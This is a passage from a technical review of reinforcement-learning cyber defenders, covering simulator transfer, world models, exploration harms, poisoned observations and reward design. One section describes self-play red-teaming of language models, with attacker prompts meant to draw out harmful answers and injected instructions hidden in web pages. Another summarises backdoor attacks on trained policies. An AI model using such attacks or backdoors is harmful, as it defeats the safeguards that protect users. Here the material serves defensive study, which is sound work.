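The graph-based defender protected the server against a new attacker that had only the original actions, although the defender's average penalty was 42, compared with 15 against BLine. This supports King and colleagues' claim for attackers that use known actions in new ways, but the claim fails when attackers gain new actions.

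When a defender is tested by training an attacker against it, the attacker's reward affects how strong the defender appears. With the standard reward alone, the competition winner would have looked almost unbeatable. The stronger attackers relied on a human designer who already knew the stages of a successful attack, so the designer also brought knowledge of the attacker into the simulator.

These attackers could also practise on the defender thousands of times, an advantage most intruders lack. To do the same, a real attacker would need a copy of the defender, or something close to one.

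The study then retrained the graph-based defender against a mix of BLine, Meander and the new attacker. With both new capabilities enabled, the defender's average penalty against the new attacker fell from 894 to 40, and the attacker no longer disrupted the server. But the penalties against BLine and Meander rose by between 12% and 67%, depending on the attacker and the capabilities in the training mix. The retrained defender was tested only against attackers from its training mix. The study stops after the defender's first response in the double-oracle loop, so it remains unknown whether another 12,500 episodes of attacker training would produce an attacker that beats the new defender.

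Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025), in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, used a simulator that varies the attacker, the size of the network, the behaviour of its users and the defender's goal. The simulated attackers may try to steal data or encrypt it for ransom, and they can vary their timing or imitate ordinary users. The tasks become harder when the defender's average score is high and easier when it is low.

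A defender in a network with 200 machines has about 3,000 possible actions, and the list differs from network to network. Molina-Markham and colleagues therefore use general actions, such as isolating whichever machine the intrusion detector has flagged. These actions are the same in every network, so the defender can reuse what it has learned.

The varied training left out one attack, a denial of service in which a single machine floods the network with traffic. In a network of 200 machines, the defender with varied training handled this attack better after 5 million training steps than a defender trained only on this attack.

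Training on other attacks beat training on the test attack itself, perhaps because the specialist started at full difficulty, where a beginner rarely succeeds and so has little to learn from. A specialist that started with easier versions of the same attack would have been a fairer comparison. The varied training may also have included distributed denial of service, where many machines flood the network at once, so the test attack may not have been entirely new. However, the specialist gave users better service when there was no attack.

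### Moving to real software

The best-known figure for transfer out of a simulator is a 66% success rate, reported in *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the simulator later used for the CAGE challenges. Kunz and colleagues summarise it as a failure to transfer in about a third of cases. Standen and colleagues trained only attackers, with no defender opposing them, so the figure does not measure how well defenders transfer.

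The network had three machines, including the attacker's own. The attacker had to take full control of a Windows server, which takes at least seven steps, and a training run counted as successful once the attacker could do this within ten. Every training run in the simulator succeeded. Standen and colleagues then ran 21 of the trained attackers ten times each on virtual machines, with real attack software. The attackers succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs.

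Almost half of the 21 attackers succeeded every time, while four never did. Since runs of the same attacker tended to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 21 independent trials than to 210. At least one attacker failed because it had learned to rely on a detail of the simulated observations that the real software didn't produce, so it left out the step that would have taken it around a firewall.

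In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defenders on a much larger emulated network, with 37 virtual machines and scripted users who exchange emails and open files. The defenders had trained for 2 million steps in a simulator that varied the attackers, entry points and network layouts. On the emulated network, they faced Lore, an automated attack tool, for two hours at a time. Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

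Lore ran in two modes. In one it headed directly for the payroll server and ignored machines off the route, and in the other it explored. The defender's cost at each step depended on how sensitive the compromised machines were and how badly users needed the ones it had shut down or blocked. These are the average total costs with the scripted users at work:

| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
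|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert, by a fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned, with perfect alerts in training | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned, with 1% errors in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The defender trained with perfect alerts incurred the highest penalty in both modes, mainly from its own shutdowns and blocks. Against the exploring attacker, these accounted for 12,456 of the penalty, and compromised machines for only 1,815. The defender had learned in the simulator that every alert meant an attack, but on the emulated network, each kind of attack step had on average a 3.3% chance of being falsely reported every 30 seconds when users were active.

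Adding errors to the simulated alerts at a rate of only 1% cut the cost of shutdowns and blocks to 5,565. The resulting defender had the lowest cost of any automated defender against the exploring attacker, although its results varied a lot from run to run. Against the direct attacker, its cost was still twice that of doing nothing. The human operators did about as well as doing nothing against the direct attacker and far better than any automated defender against the exploring attacker, but there were only five of them.

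The attacker wasn't fully unknown in this test either. The defender's input consisted of the simulator's categories of attack step, so the researchers had to assign real alerts to those categories, which they did using a week of recordings of Lore and the scripted users. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias. An attacker that sets off different alerts could go unnoticed, even if the policy would have responded correctly had its steps been detected.

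The researchers' first version of the blocking action also cut off alerts from the blocked machine, so the defender could no longer see what happened there. In addition, a fault kept Lore from attacking properly for several rounds, and the researchers credited their defenders with stopping it. They noticed the fault only when they added a defender that does nothing and it performed very well.

### Building a better simulator

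Hicks and colleagues say that the choice of learning algorithm is not the main bottleneck in this field. They divide the difference between training and use into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between simulated machines, users and attackers and real ones. The *modelling gap* covers how the designer turns a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Nyberg and colleagues' false alerts from ordinary users are part of the virtualisation gap, while their translation of alerts into categories is part of the modelling gap.

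Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with a small version of the problem and a fixed attacker, because errors are easier to find there. Attackers should then become more varied, acting randomly, changing strategy and adapting, and where possible both sides should learn together. Simulated users should follow real activity logs. At each stage, the designer should check against real software that actions are possible and produce the expected effects and observations.

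Timing needs particular care because most simulators have the attacker and defender take turns, with every action lasting one step. On a real network, a scan may take seconds and a repair many minutes, and the attacker can keep acting during both. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to simulate these delays and overlaps, or at least to measure how much a policy depends on the order of turns.

They also advise against judging a defender by its average reward alone. Evaluators should test several independent training runs and report which machines the attacker reached and how the defender responded. In Nyberg and colleagues' test, for example, the defender with the highest total cost was also the best at containing the attack, which the total cost alone would not have shown.

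Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence research programme that moved a defender from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. The programme had some success, but only after a major engineering effort.

### Language models trained against a learned attacker

Self-play can also train language models to resist misuse, as in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). In a typical set-up, an attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, a defender answers them, and another model judges the answers. The attacker earns a reward if the answer is harmful, and the defender earns one if it is safe. A single model can play both attacker and defender. A defender could score perfectly by refusing every request, so training also has to include harmless requests and reward helpful answers to them.

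Transfer is less of a problem for language models than in network defence, because the model being trained is the one people will use. The designer also doesn't have to list the possible attacks, since the attacker can write any text. But the designer's assumptions still affect training through the rules of the exchange and the judge. A model trained only on single prompts has not encountered an attacker that spreads a request over a long conversation or hides instructions in a web page. If the judge overlooks some kind of harm, neither the attacker nor the defender learns anything about it.

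If self-play reached an equilibrium, the defender would get at least its minimax value against every attack the rules allow. Training usually ends long before anyone could show that it had reached one, and an attacker that has found one successful attack may keep repeating it instead of trying others.

Language-model defences that stop nearly every attack on a fixed list have often done much worse against attacks that people design specifically for them. Training against an attacker that also learns should help, because the attacks change as the defence improves. But a defender's success against its training partner is weak evidence of how it would do against other attackers. A better test, which the CAGE 2 winner failed, is to freeze the defender and then train a new attacker against it with a large training budget.

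## Learning on a running network with few interactions

A defender that trains on real software avoids the errors of a hand-built simulator, but it gets far fewer episodes. *Model-based* reinforcement learning makes more of each one. The defender uses its real episodes to learn a *world model*, a program that predicts the observation and reward that will follow each action, and then practises on the predictions. The loop has four steps:

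1. Run the current policy on the network for a few episodes and record the observations, actions and rewards.
2. Adjust the world model so that it predicts the recorded episodes better.
3. Start from moments in those records and let the world model generate what follows as the policy picks actions.
4. Adjust the policy to favour actions that did well in these imagined episodes, and return to step 1.

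*Model-free* methods such as Q-learning and PPO skip the second and third steps and improve the policy directly from real experience.

Imagined episodes help because they can combine events from separate episodes. Suppose the defender once saw an intruder move from a web server to the time server, and on another day isolated the time server during a backup. A world model fitted to both episodes can predict what would happen if the defender isolated the time server during an intrusion, even though the defender has never done so.

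The world model's predictions may be wrong, and errors accumulate. If each imagined step has a 2% chance of going wrong, a sequence of 30 steps stays correct only about 55% of the time. The policy can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes until new real episodes correct them. A kind of attack that never occurred in the real episodes is unlikely to appear in the imagined ones.

### A world model of the office network

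Du and Kiekintveld applied this loop to their eight-machine office network. Their method, FOE-Dreamer, builds on Dreamer, a family of model-based methods that had learned to play Atari games and Minecraft from relatively little experience.

Each training run lasted three days and used eight identical copies of the network in parallel. At 500 seconds per episode, one copy has time for 518 episodes in three days, and eight copies have time for about 4,100 episodes, or 415,000 steps. The true number must be lower, because restoring the machines from snapshots takes 35 to 90 seconds. If they were restored after every episode, the eight copies would have time for only 3,500 to 3,900 episodes, even without pauses for learning.

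A company has only one copy of its network. Collecting 4,100 episodes there would take 24 days under continuous attack, or nearly 14 months at ten attacks a day.

The two scripted attackers use the same three tests for decoys. They compare a service's greeting with that of genuine software, try a discovered password once, and run a command after breaking in to check whether the machine is real. A single suspicious result deters the cautious attacker, Avoidant. The opportunistic attacker, Enticed, ignores an odd greeting, skips a password that fails, and moves on to other targets if a machine looks fake after a break-in.

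An alert may come from the attacker, from a user or from something the defender did. To keep these apart, the world model divides its summary of the network into two parts. One part, z, is meant for whatever the defender's actions can change, such as whether a machine is isolated. The other, u, is meant for user activity. The world model predicts them with

p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) and p(uₜ | uₜ₋₁)

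where aₜ₋₁ is the defender's last action. The policy receives z but not u, so that a burst of ordinary traffic has less influence on what it learns.

This division assumes that the defender's actions don't affect what users do. Isolating or rebooting a machine ends users' sessions, so the assumption fails for the most disruptive actions. Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge this and say that the design encourages the separation but doesn't guarantee it.

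The opponent model summarises the last ten observations and actions (50 seconds) as 64 numbers. It learns to predict the attacker's next action and target from this summary, and the policy receives the summary along with z.

Each imagined episode lasts 30 steps, or 150 seconds of network time. The defender keeps updating its summary of the attacker from the imagined observations throughout the episode.

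### Scores after three days

The scores below are averages over five training runs. All rewards are penalties, so scores nearer zero are better.

| Defender | Against Avoidant | Against Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Without separate user activity | −62 | −48 |
| World model alone | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| IQN | −118 | −84 |
| Expert rule | −138 | −88 |

Rainbow and IQN are standard model-free methods, and each had the same three days. The expert rule plants decoys at the start, isolates any machine that triggers one or raises a serious alert, and reboots an isolated machine once if it stays quiet. All six defenders did better than acting at random or doing nothing.

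FOE-Dreamer beats Rainbow by 54 points against Avoidant and by 38 against Enticed. The world model alone accounts for 24 and 18 of these points, slightly less than half. Adding the opponent model gains another 16 and 10, and separating out user activity gains the remaining 14 and 10. These shares depend on the order in which the parts are added, and Du and Kiekintveld did not test separating out user activity without the opponent model.

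Five runs are enough to establish FOE-Dreamer's overall lead, which is about five standard errors or more against each attacker. We can't be confident about each part's contribution from so few runs, because each row from FOE-Dreamer down to Rainbow differs from the next by only 1.3 to 2.3 standard errors.

The opponent model also learned from the attacker's true actions and targets, which Rainbow and IQN never received. The world model alone did not use this information either, so comparing it with Rainbow and IQN is fairer. It reduced penalties by about a quarter relative to Rainbow, while the full method reduced them by about half.

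It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from sample efficiency. Rainbow and IQN stopped improving against Avoidant before the third day, so more episodes might not have helped them catch up. The world model may have benefited from its memory of earlier observations as well as from imagined practice.

Du and Kiekintveld checked whether the two parts of the world model, u and z, worked as intended. A simple formula based on u explained 72% to 79% of the variation in user activity, compared with 14% to 18% for one based on z. This is good evidence that u contains most of the information about users.

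A second check is less convincing. The defender's action could be predicted correctly 71% of the time from z and 21% of the time from u, compared with 17% by guessing. But the policy selects the action using z, without access to u, so a large difference was to be expected.

### Obstacles to using it on a real network

In production, the defender has no list of the intruder's actions. Investigators can reconstruct some of them afterwards, but slowly and with gaps. Without such a list, the opponent model can't be trained this way, so the scores for the world model alone may better indicate what the method could achieve.

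The defender also faced the same two scripted attackers in training and in the final test, and neither attacker learns. Du and Kiekintveld do not claim that the policy would work against other attackers, and they warn that a production network might need more than three days of training. They chose settings such as the length of imagined episodes by comparing results on the test network, and the three-day figure does not include the extra real episodes this required.

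The finished defender had recurring problems even against familiar attackers. It sometimes used both of its decoys against Enticed within the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved to another machine. Against Avoidant, it sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting a machine while it was still unsure which attacker it faced, which disrupted users for no benefit. Sudden bursts of user activity temporarily upset the separation between z and u.

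When an intruder rewrites a maintenance script to gain full control of a machine, any defender using these alerts would receive none until the script next runs.

### Learning how attacks spread

FOE-Dreamer has to learn almost everything about the network from experience. In *Adaptive Cyber Defense Against Multi-Stage Attacks Using Learning-Based POMDP* (Hu, Zhu and Liu, 2020), the defender already has an *attack graph* like Barth and colleagues', with a vertex for each machine and an edge for each exploit that leads from one machine to another. The defender doesn't know how likely each exploit is to succeed or how much damage it would do.

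The attacker tries every exploit within reach. If two compromised machines both give access to a database server, and their exploits succeed 50% and 40% of the time, the attacker takes the server in the next step with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%. A few machines can be compromised only if the attacker already controls all the machines that lead to them. A compromised machine stays compromised until the defender reinstalls it.

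In the simulated network of ten machines, the defender inspects three machines at each step and can reinstall up to three. Inspections are always accurate, but the defender must estimate the condition of the other seven. It receives a score that starts at 100 and falls with every compromised machine and every unnecessary reinstallation.

The defender learns the probabilities using *Thompson sampling*. At the start of each 100-step episode, it draws a set of probabilities at random, favouring those that fit its records, and treats them as true until the next episode. Suppose an exploit has succeeded three times in ten attempts. About two-thirds of the draws for that exploit will then lie between 20% and 46%. After 30 successes in 100 attempts, the same share will lie between 26% and 35%. The defender therefore tries out a wide range of assumptions at first and a narrower range as evidence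 accumulates.

The original algorithm took 564 seconds of computing per step. For long tests, Hu and colleagues used a version based on Q-learning, which took 5.6 seconds. In this version, the sampled probabilities affect only the defender's estimate of which machines are compromised. The defender chooses its actions using a table of values that is updated after each step.

Over 10,000 steps, the defender that used Thompson sampling scored about 50 per step, compared with about 40 for one that acted at random. A third defender differed from the first only in treating the frequencies in its records as the true probabilities. It scored only about 30, so learning from experience without enough exploration was worse than acting at random. For most of the test, the third defender's estimate was wrong for more than three of the ten machines on average, compared with about 1.5 for the first.

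Even the better defender learned little about how attacks spread. The average error in its transition probabilities fell by only 9.5% over the 10,000 steps, probably because the algorithm doesn't use the attack graph when it learns. It keeps separate probabilities for each of about 4 million permitted combinations of network state and defender action. In 10,000 steps, the defender can try at most one in 400 of them. If it used the graph, it would have fewer than 100 exploit probabilities to learn, and each attempt would improve its predictions in many different states.

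The method is also slow for its intended use, which is to protect a network until a patch is available. Hu and colleagues cite an average wait of 59 days for a patch for the five most exploited new vulnerabilities of 2014. To fit 10,000 steps into 59 days, the defender would have to act every eight and a half minutes. Human analysts are supposed to do the accurate inspections, and they would have to examine three machines each time.

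Hu and colleagues assume that the exploit probabilities never change, and they report that ten machines already exhausted their computer's memory.

### When every model of the attacker may be wrong

A defender may start with a few candidate models, none of them correct. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of an existing ransomware program, so many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. But NotPetya was designed to destroy data, and the mistake delayed an effective response.

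Their method, *conjectural online learning*, gives each candidate model a probability and repeats three steps:

1. After each observation, the defender multiplies every model's probability by how likely that model made the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
2. It draws one model at random according to these probabilities and uses it to predict the attacker's behaviour.
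3. It compares its options by calculating the next few steps under that model, assumes that it will follow a simple fixed policy afterwards, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

As with meta-learning, the defender can become almost certain of a false model if the true one isn't on its list. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time, but the defender considers only rates of 20% and 60%. After 15 successes in 50 attempts, the odds favour 20% by about 2,400 to 1. Hammar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probabilities concentrate on the models that best fit the observations. Even those models may fit poorly, and in their simulations the defender's costs rose with the error in its model.

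Looking ahead never makes the policy worse according to the defender's own model. If the model also predicts the next ℓ steps correctly, there is a bound on the remaining shortfall from the best possible cost:

shortfall with lookahead ≤ 2γ^ℓ / (1 − γ) × shortfall of the fixed policy

For γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 18 with one step of lookahead and drops below 1 only at 29 steps. The bound is therefore weak for a defender that looks only a few steps ahead, and looking further is hard because the time needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with ℓ.

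The main use case is a network of 64 servers. At each step the attacker can try to compromise another server or wait, and the defender can recover all the servers or wait. The attacker sees everything, as in the three-state game from *CSLE*, but the defender sees only a weighted count of alerts.

The defender has much less to learn about the attacker than in the NotPetya example. In one simulation, it knew the attacker's goal and method of planning, and had to find out only whether the attacker looked one or two steps ahead. It settled on the right answer after five steps. A companion paper, *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* (Li, Hammar and colleagues, 2024), reports the same speed. It also points out that a defender may settle on the wrong planning depth even if the right one is among those it considers. Attacker and defender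 have different information, so a false model can sometimes explain the defender's observations better than the true one.

More candidates make learning slower. The method took 6.7 minutes to converge with two possible planning depths, 137 minutes with eight, and 195 minutes with four depths and 192 possible versions of the network.

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) repeats the claim that conjectural learning converges faster than reinforcement learning, but this depends on which methods are compared. Two methods in which both sides learn took about 15 and 80 hours. PPO took nine minutes against an attacker that never changes, which is faster than conjectural learning with three or more planning depths. Hammar and colleagues caution that the methods look for different kinds of solution and start with different information. The times also don't show how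 many interactions each method needs.

The defender could learn from so few observations partly because the researchers had already measured alerts about 100,000 times on an emulated copy of the network. They used these measurements to estimate how alert counts depend on the number of compromised servers.

The defender ran on the emulated network itself in only one of the five scenarios. There it blocked IP addresses that triggered alerts, and the researchers compared it with fixed rules in Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. Blocking only on high-priority alerts spared most ordinary users but let more attacks through, while blocking on medium-priority alerts stopped more attacks but also blocked more users. The learning defender was among the best at both stopping attacks and sparing users, and it adjusted when the pattern of alerts changed at step 50.

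In this scenario, however, the defender's two candidate models were exactly the alert patterns before and after the change. The test on real software therefore shows that the defender can switch between two correct models, but not how well it copes when all its models are wrong. The attacker also attacked at every step, whatever the defender did.

A changing network or attacker remains difficult for this method. The defender's beliefs about the network are guaranteed to settle only if the network stops changing, and they never settled in a simulation where the number of users changed at every step. Bayes' rule also gives old observations as much weight as new ones, so the longer an attacker keeps to one pattern, the longer the defender may take to recognise a new one. A patient attacker could exploit this.

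## How exploration harms a live system

A defender that learns on a real network has to try actions before it knows what they do. These actions can cut off users or let an attack through, and an attacker who knows the defender is learning can falsify its training data. Nobody seems to have measured this harm in production. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no production network where a defender learned its responses by reinforcement learning, so the evidence comes from simulators and emulated networks.

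### Interrupting users

In the office network, isolating or rebooting a machine ends its users' sessions. Isolation takes less than a second and a reboot two to six seconds, while the scripted users' administrator sessions last 20 to 30 seconds and their file transfers 30 to 60 seconds, so either action can easily interrupt one. The damage can also spread to other machines, since isolating the database breaks the internal web server's regular queries to it.

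Even a little exploration causes many interruptions. A defender that acts every five seconds makes 17,280 choices a day. If it makes 1% of them at random, picking equally among the five kinds of action, exploration alone will lead it to isolate or reboot a machine about 69 times a day.

These trials can also mislead the defender. In Du and Kiekintveld's network, a user's attempt to reach an isolated machine fails and raises an alert. The defender may mistake that alert for a sign of an attack and isolate another machine.

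Practising in a simulator first doesn't necessarily help. Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained without simulated users may learn to stop attacks by disrupting normal traffic, because nothing in its training penalises this.

Some defenders still restore many machines unnecessarily after training. In CAGE 4, a later competition in the CAGE series, a team of defenders protects a company network for 500 steps. The simulator subtracts one point whenever a defender restores a machine to a clean state, whether or not the machine was compromised. Rice and colleagues found that these deductions made up 41.4% of the total penalty for KEEP, one of the two defenders that researchers usually compare against. KEEP made nearly 80 restorations per episode, and by its own criterion only 45.6% of them were correct.

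However, the points are an imperfect measure of disruption. If a defender orders a restoration while it is still busy with its previous action, the simulator does not carry out the order but still adds the penalty for it. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check that keeps the other defender, H-MARL, from giving such orders, H-MARL's penalty rose by 146 points per episode, although the same actions took place on the network.

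### Letting attacks through

Trying a weak defence, or holding back a good one, does harm if an attacker takes advantage. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) compared five defences in simulated networks similar to CAGE 2 and counted how often the attacker disrupted a critical server. Averaged over 100 episodes, the count was 2 for the best learned defence, 29 and 99 for two other learned ones, 837 for a rule that only restores machines, and 964 for monitoring alone. A learner doesn't know this ranking when it starts, so it may try monitoring alone. One episode of that would allow, on average, as many disruptions as 482 episodes of the best defence.

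The harm can also continue long after the trial. Wolk and colleagues report that a CAGE 2 defender that does nothing against Meander, the attacker that has to explore the network, loses an average of 39 points in 30-step games, 268 in 50-step games and 972 in 100-step games. That is about 1.3 points per step over the first 30 steps and 14 per step over the last 50. Waiting therefore looks almost harmless at first, while the attacker is gaining the access it will use later.

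Reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, but the defender still has to find out which of its many earlier choices caused the loss. It also may not be able to undo the damage. For example, if an attacker has copied customer records, restoring the database server doesn't remove the attacker's copy.

Foley and Highnam (2024) point out in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* that a defender must counter every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose each attack has one decisive moment, and the defender explores 1% of the time. Over 100 attacks, there is a 63% chance that it will be exploring during at least one of those moments.

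How much harm a lapse does depends on the attacker, which the defender doesn't know. Rice and colleagues changed the standard CAGE 4 attacker so that it took control of machines faster and spent more of its time disrupting services, without giving it any new actions. KEEP's penalty rose from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL's from 136 to 843, about a sixfold increase in both cases. A designer who estimates the harm from exploration using only the standard attacker could greatly underestimate it.

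### Falsified training data

An attacker can mislead a learning defender by choosing targets that suggest false preferences, as in the security games. It can also do so more directly by changing what the defender observes. A false alert may cause one bad response from a defender that has finished learning, but if the defender is still learning, the alert can also affect how it responds in later episodes.

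Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, tested this on an emulated network of 32 nodes. In a *software-defined network*, a central program controls where traffic goes, and a defender can use it to cut off or reconnect any node. Three nodes near the attacker's entry points were already compromised. The defender had to protect a critical server, which it could move, and keep as many other nodes as possible safe and connected to that server. Without tampering, two standard learning methods saved 21 and 20 nodes.

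The attacker then falsified the status of two nodes at each training step, making a compromised one look clean and a clean one look compromised. When it could choose any nodes and had full access to the defender's neural network, it reduced the average number of nodes saved to 3.3 and 4.9. Limiting the attacker to a few fixed nodes made the tampering less effective, but the defender still saved fewer than half as many nodes as without tampering.

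Keeping the neural network secret gave little protection. An attacker that trained its own substitute defender and used it to choose which reports to falsify did almost as much damage as one that knew the network. Tampering with only the first three steps of each episode also worked.

False rewards did less harm than false observations. When the attacker reversed the sign of 5% of the rewards, the defender took longer to learn, sometimes much longer, but still found the best actions. However, the attacker could falsify observations at every step, so this comparison doesn't show that rewards are safer to leave unprotected.

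*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) reports tests in which the attacker knew the layout of the whole 100-node network but could see only about a third or half of the nodes. The attacker also had no access to the defender's neural network. In the most damaging version, it could falsify up to four nodes at each step, and it compromised the critical server in almost every run.

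The 2018 paper suggested a countermeasure that slightly increases the reward for actions that seem to work. It did not perform well on the larger network, so Han and colleagues developed another. The defender assumes that some reported statuses are false, looks for the corrections that would most favour the action it currently considers best, and trains on the corrected reports. The critical server then fell in less than 30% of runs on average. When there was no tampering, the corrections did little harm to what the defender learned, but searching for them made training much slower.

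This countermeasure uses the defender's current beliefs to correct its observations. That seems risky early in training, when those beliefs are mostly wrong, or when a real attacker does something new.

In both papers, the attacker could also change carefully chosen status reports throughout training. A real intruder can probably hide its presence on a machine it controls, but would find it much harder to tamper this precisely for thousands of episodes. Du and Kiekintveld don't include tampering in their tests.

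Later work on reinforcement learning in general considers attackers who plant a *backdoor*, so that the trained policy behaves normally until a particular signal appears in its observations. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In *SleeperNets* (2024), the attacker alters the recorded observations and rewards after each episode, when it already knows how the episode went.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends isolating training systems to make them very hard for attackers to reach. An organisation could protect its stored records and reward calculations this way, but it can't fully isolate the observations of a defender that learns on a live network, because the attacker's activity produces some of them.

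### Is acting at random worse than doing nothing?

One might expect random actions to do more harm than leaving the network alone. In the office network, they did slightly less:

| Defender | Against Avoidant | Against Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rule | −138 | −88 |
| Acts at random | −152 | −242 |
| Does nothing | −178 | −285 |

Acting at random gained 26 points against the cautious attacker and 43 against the opportunistic one. With five runs each, these gains are 1.6 and 1.9 standard errors, so they could be due to chance. The gains were larger in CAGE 2, where the random defender scored −727 against BLine and −566 against Meander in 100-step games, compared with −1,134 and −972 for doing nothing. Some random actions happen to remove the attacker or get in its way.

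However, every one of these episodes included an attacker. On a real network, most eight-minute periods contain no attack, and interrupting users during them brings no immediate benefit. Du and Kiekintveld did not test episodes without an attacker, so the calculation below is a rough extension of their results.

Let p be the share of episodes with an attack, g the average gain from acting at random in those episodes, and c the average cost of doing so in a quiet one. Random action does more harm than good if

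c > p g / (1 − p)

If one episode in 100 contains an attack, the threshold is 0.26 points when g is 26 points and 0.43 points when g is 43. The random defender isolates or reboots a machine about 40 times per episode, so an average penalty of 0.007 points per action would bring the total penalty above the lower threshold. One attack in 100 episodes is one every 14 hours. With one attack a month, the lower threshold falls to about 0.005 points per episode.

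We can use the rules of CAGE 2 to estimate how many points a random defender loses in an episode without an attack. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, report that the defender has 145 actions. If there is one restore action for each of the 13 machines, a random defender makes about nine restorations in 100 steps. Each restoration loses one point, so the random defender loses about nine points, while a defender that does nothing loses none. Acting at random gains about 407 points under attack, so it breaks even with doing nothing when roughly one episode in 46 contains an attack. If the simulator also penalized other disruption, attacks would have to be more frequent for random actions to break even.

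For a network that already has a defence, exploration should be compared with that defence, not with doing nothing. In the office network, acting at random scored 14 points worse than the expert rule against Avoidant and 154 points worse against Enticed. Most learners explore in only a small share of steps, so they would lose less, but they could still do worse than the defence they replace.

### Rare losses and average scores

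All these comparisons use average scores, which, like regret, can hide rare disasters. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) makes them easier to see because it averages only the worst results, for example the worst 5%.

Suppose a steady defender loses 1 point in every episode, while an erratic one loses nothing in 99 episodes out of 100 and 80 points in the other. The erratic defender's average loss is only 0.8 points, so training for average reward would favour it. But its CVaR, the average loss over the worst 5% of episodes, is 16 points, compared with 1 for the steady defender. Bates and colleagues recommend reporting CVaR alongside the average.

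Measuring rare losses takes many episodes. If 1,000 episodes pass without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. With eight-minute episodes running back to back, that rate would mean about one disaster every two days.

When Rice and colleagues repeatedly tested the same KEEP policy on the same 100 scenarios, its average score differed by up to 14.9 points between tests. KEEP picks its actions partly at random, and the researchers attribute 88.9% of the variation between episodes to these random choices and their consequences. Small differences in a trained defender's actions can therefore greatly affect its score, even before it starts exploring deliberately.

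### How the reward affects the risk

Most designers combine several penalties into one reward. In *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the defender loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts a critical server, 0.1 when the attacker gains full control of a machine, and 1 for restoring a machine. The penalty for restoring one machine therefore equals the penalty for losing control of ten. A defender trained on this reward may learn to tolerate an intruder until it threatens a critical server.

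Bates and colleagues called such equivalences potentially arbitrary and tested simpler rewards. In their first simulator, Yawning Titan, they set up a chain of 2 to 50 machines and an attacker whose attacks always succeed. One group of defenders earned +1 for each step in which no machine was compromised and −1 for each step in which all of them were. Another group trained on a conventional reward that penalized every compromised machine and the defender's own actions.

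For each set-up, the researchers trained 25 defenders and tested each one for 1,000 episodes. They counted compromised machines directly, including those the defender restored within the same step, which the usual scores leave out. Defenders trained with the simple reward had an average of 2.00 compromised machines, compared with 6.21 for those trained with the conventional reward. In the worst 5% of cases, the figures were 2.16 and 6.52. Both groups did much worse when the attacker could sometimes act twice before the defender responded, but the simple reward still did better, with 4.50 compromised machines against 13.24.

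Results were mixed in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the CAGE 2 simulator. The simple reward there was +1 for each step in which no machine was compromised and the attacker had not left the users' part of the network.

| Result in MiniCAGE | Simple reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines, average | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Enterprise servers fully taken over, times per episode | 1.31 | 21.80 |
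| Operational server disrupted, times per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards can make defenders more effective and less risky. The Yawning Titan results support this. In MiniCAGE, though, the simple reward improved the average result but made the worst outcomes worse, and the attacker disrupted the most important server about nine times as often.

Another reward tested in Yawning Titan penalised only the worst outcome, so defenders lost a point only when every machine was compromised. They ended with an average of 10.29 compromised machines, the worst result of any reward. As a defender improves, this outcome becomes rarer and the defender has less to learn from. On a live network, a defender with this kind of reward could keep learning only if the worst outcome kept happening.

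Rewarding the defender for keeping the network clean avoids that problem, but only a simulator can show at every step whether any machine is compromised. If the reward were based on the network's own alerts, the defender would also earn points whenever an intruder went undetected.

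## Blocking unsafe actions during training

The most direct way to prevent harm from exploration is to limit which actions the defender can take at each step. These limits can apply from the start of training, before the defender has learned anything.

### Action masks

An *action mask* is a list of the actions that the defender may not take at the current step. The defender's neural network assigns a score zₐ to each action a, and the software normally picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(zₐ). To apply the mask, the software adds a large negative number to the score of each listed action, which reduces that action's probability to almost zero.

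Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, tested masks in a simulator of the system that runs a ship's propulsion and chilled water. At each step the defender can wait, or it can pick a machine and contain it, eradicate the infection or recover the machine. A security expert helped to write five rules:

- If a machine has no alert, the defender can't contain it or eradicate anything on it.
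- It can't contain a machine twice.
- It can't eradicate or recover before it has contained the machine.
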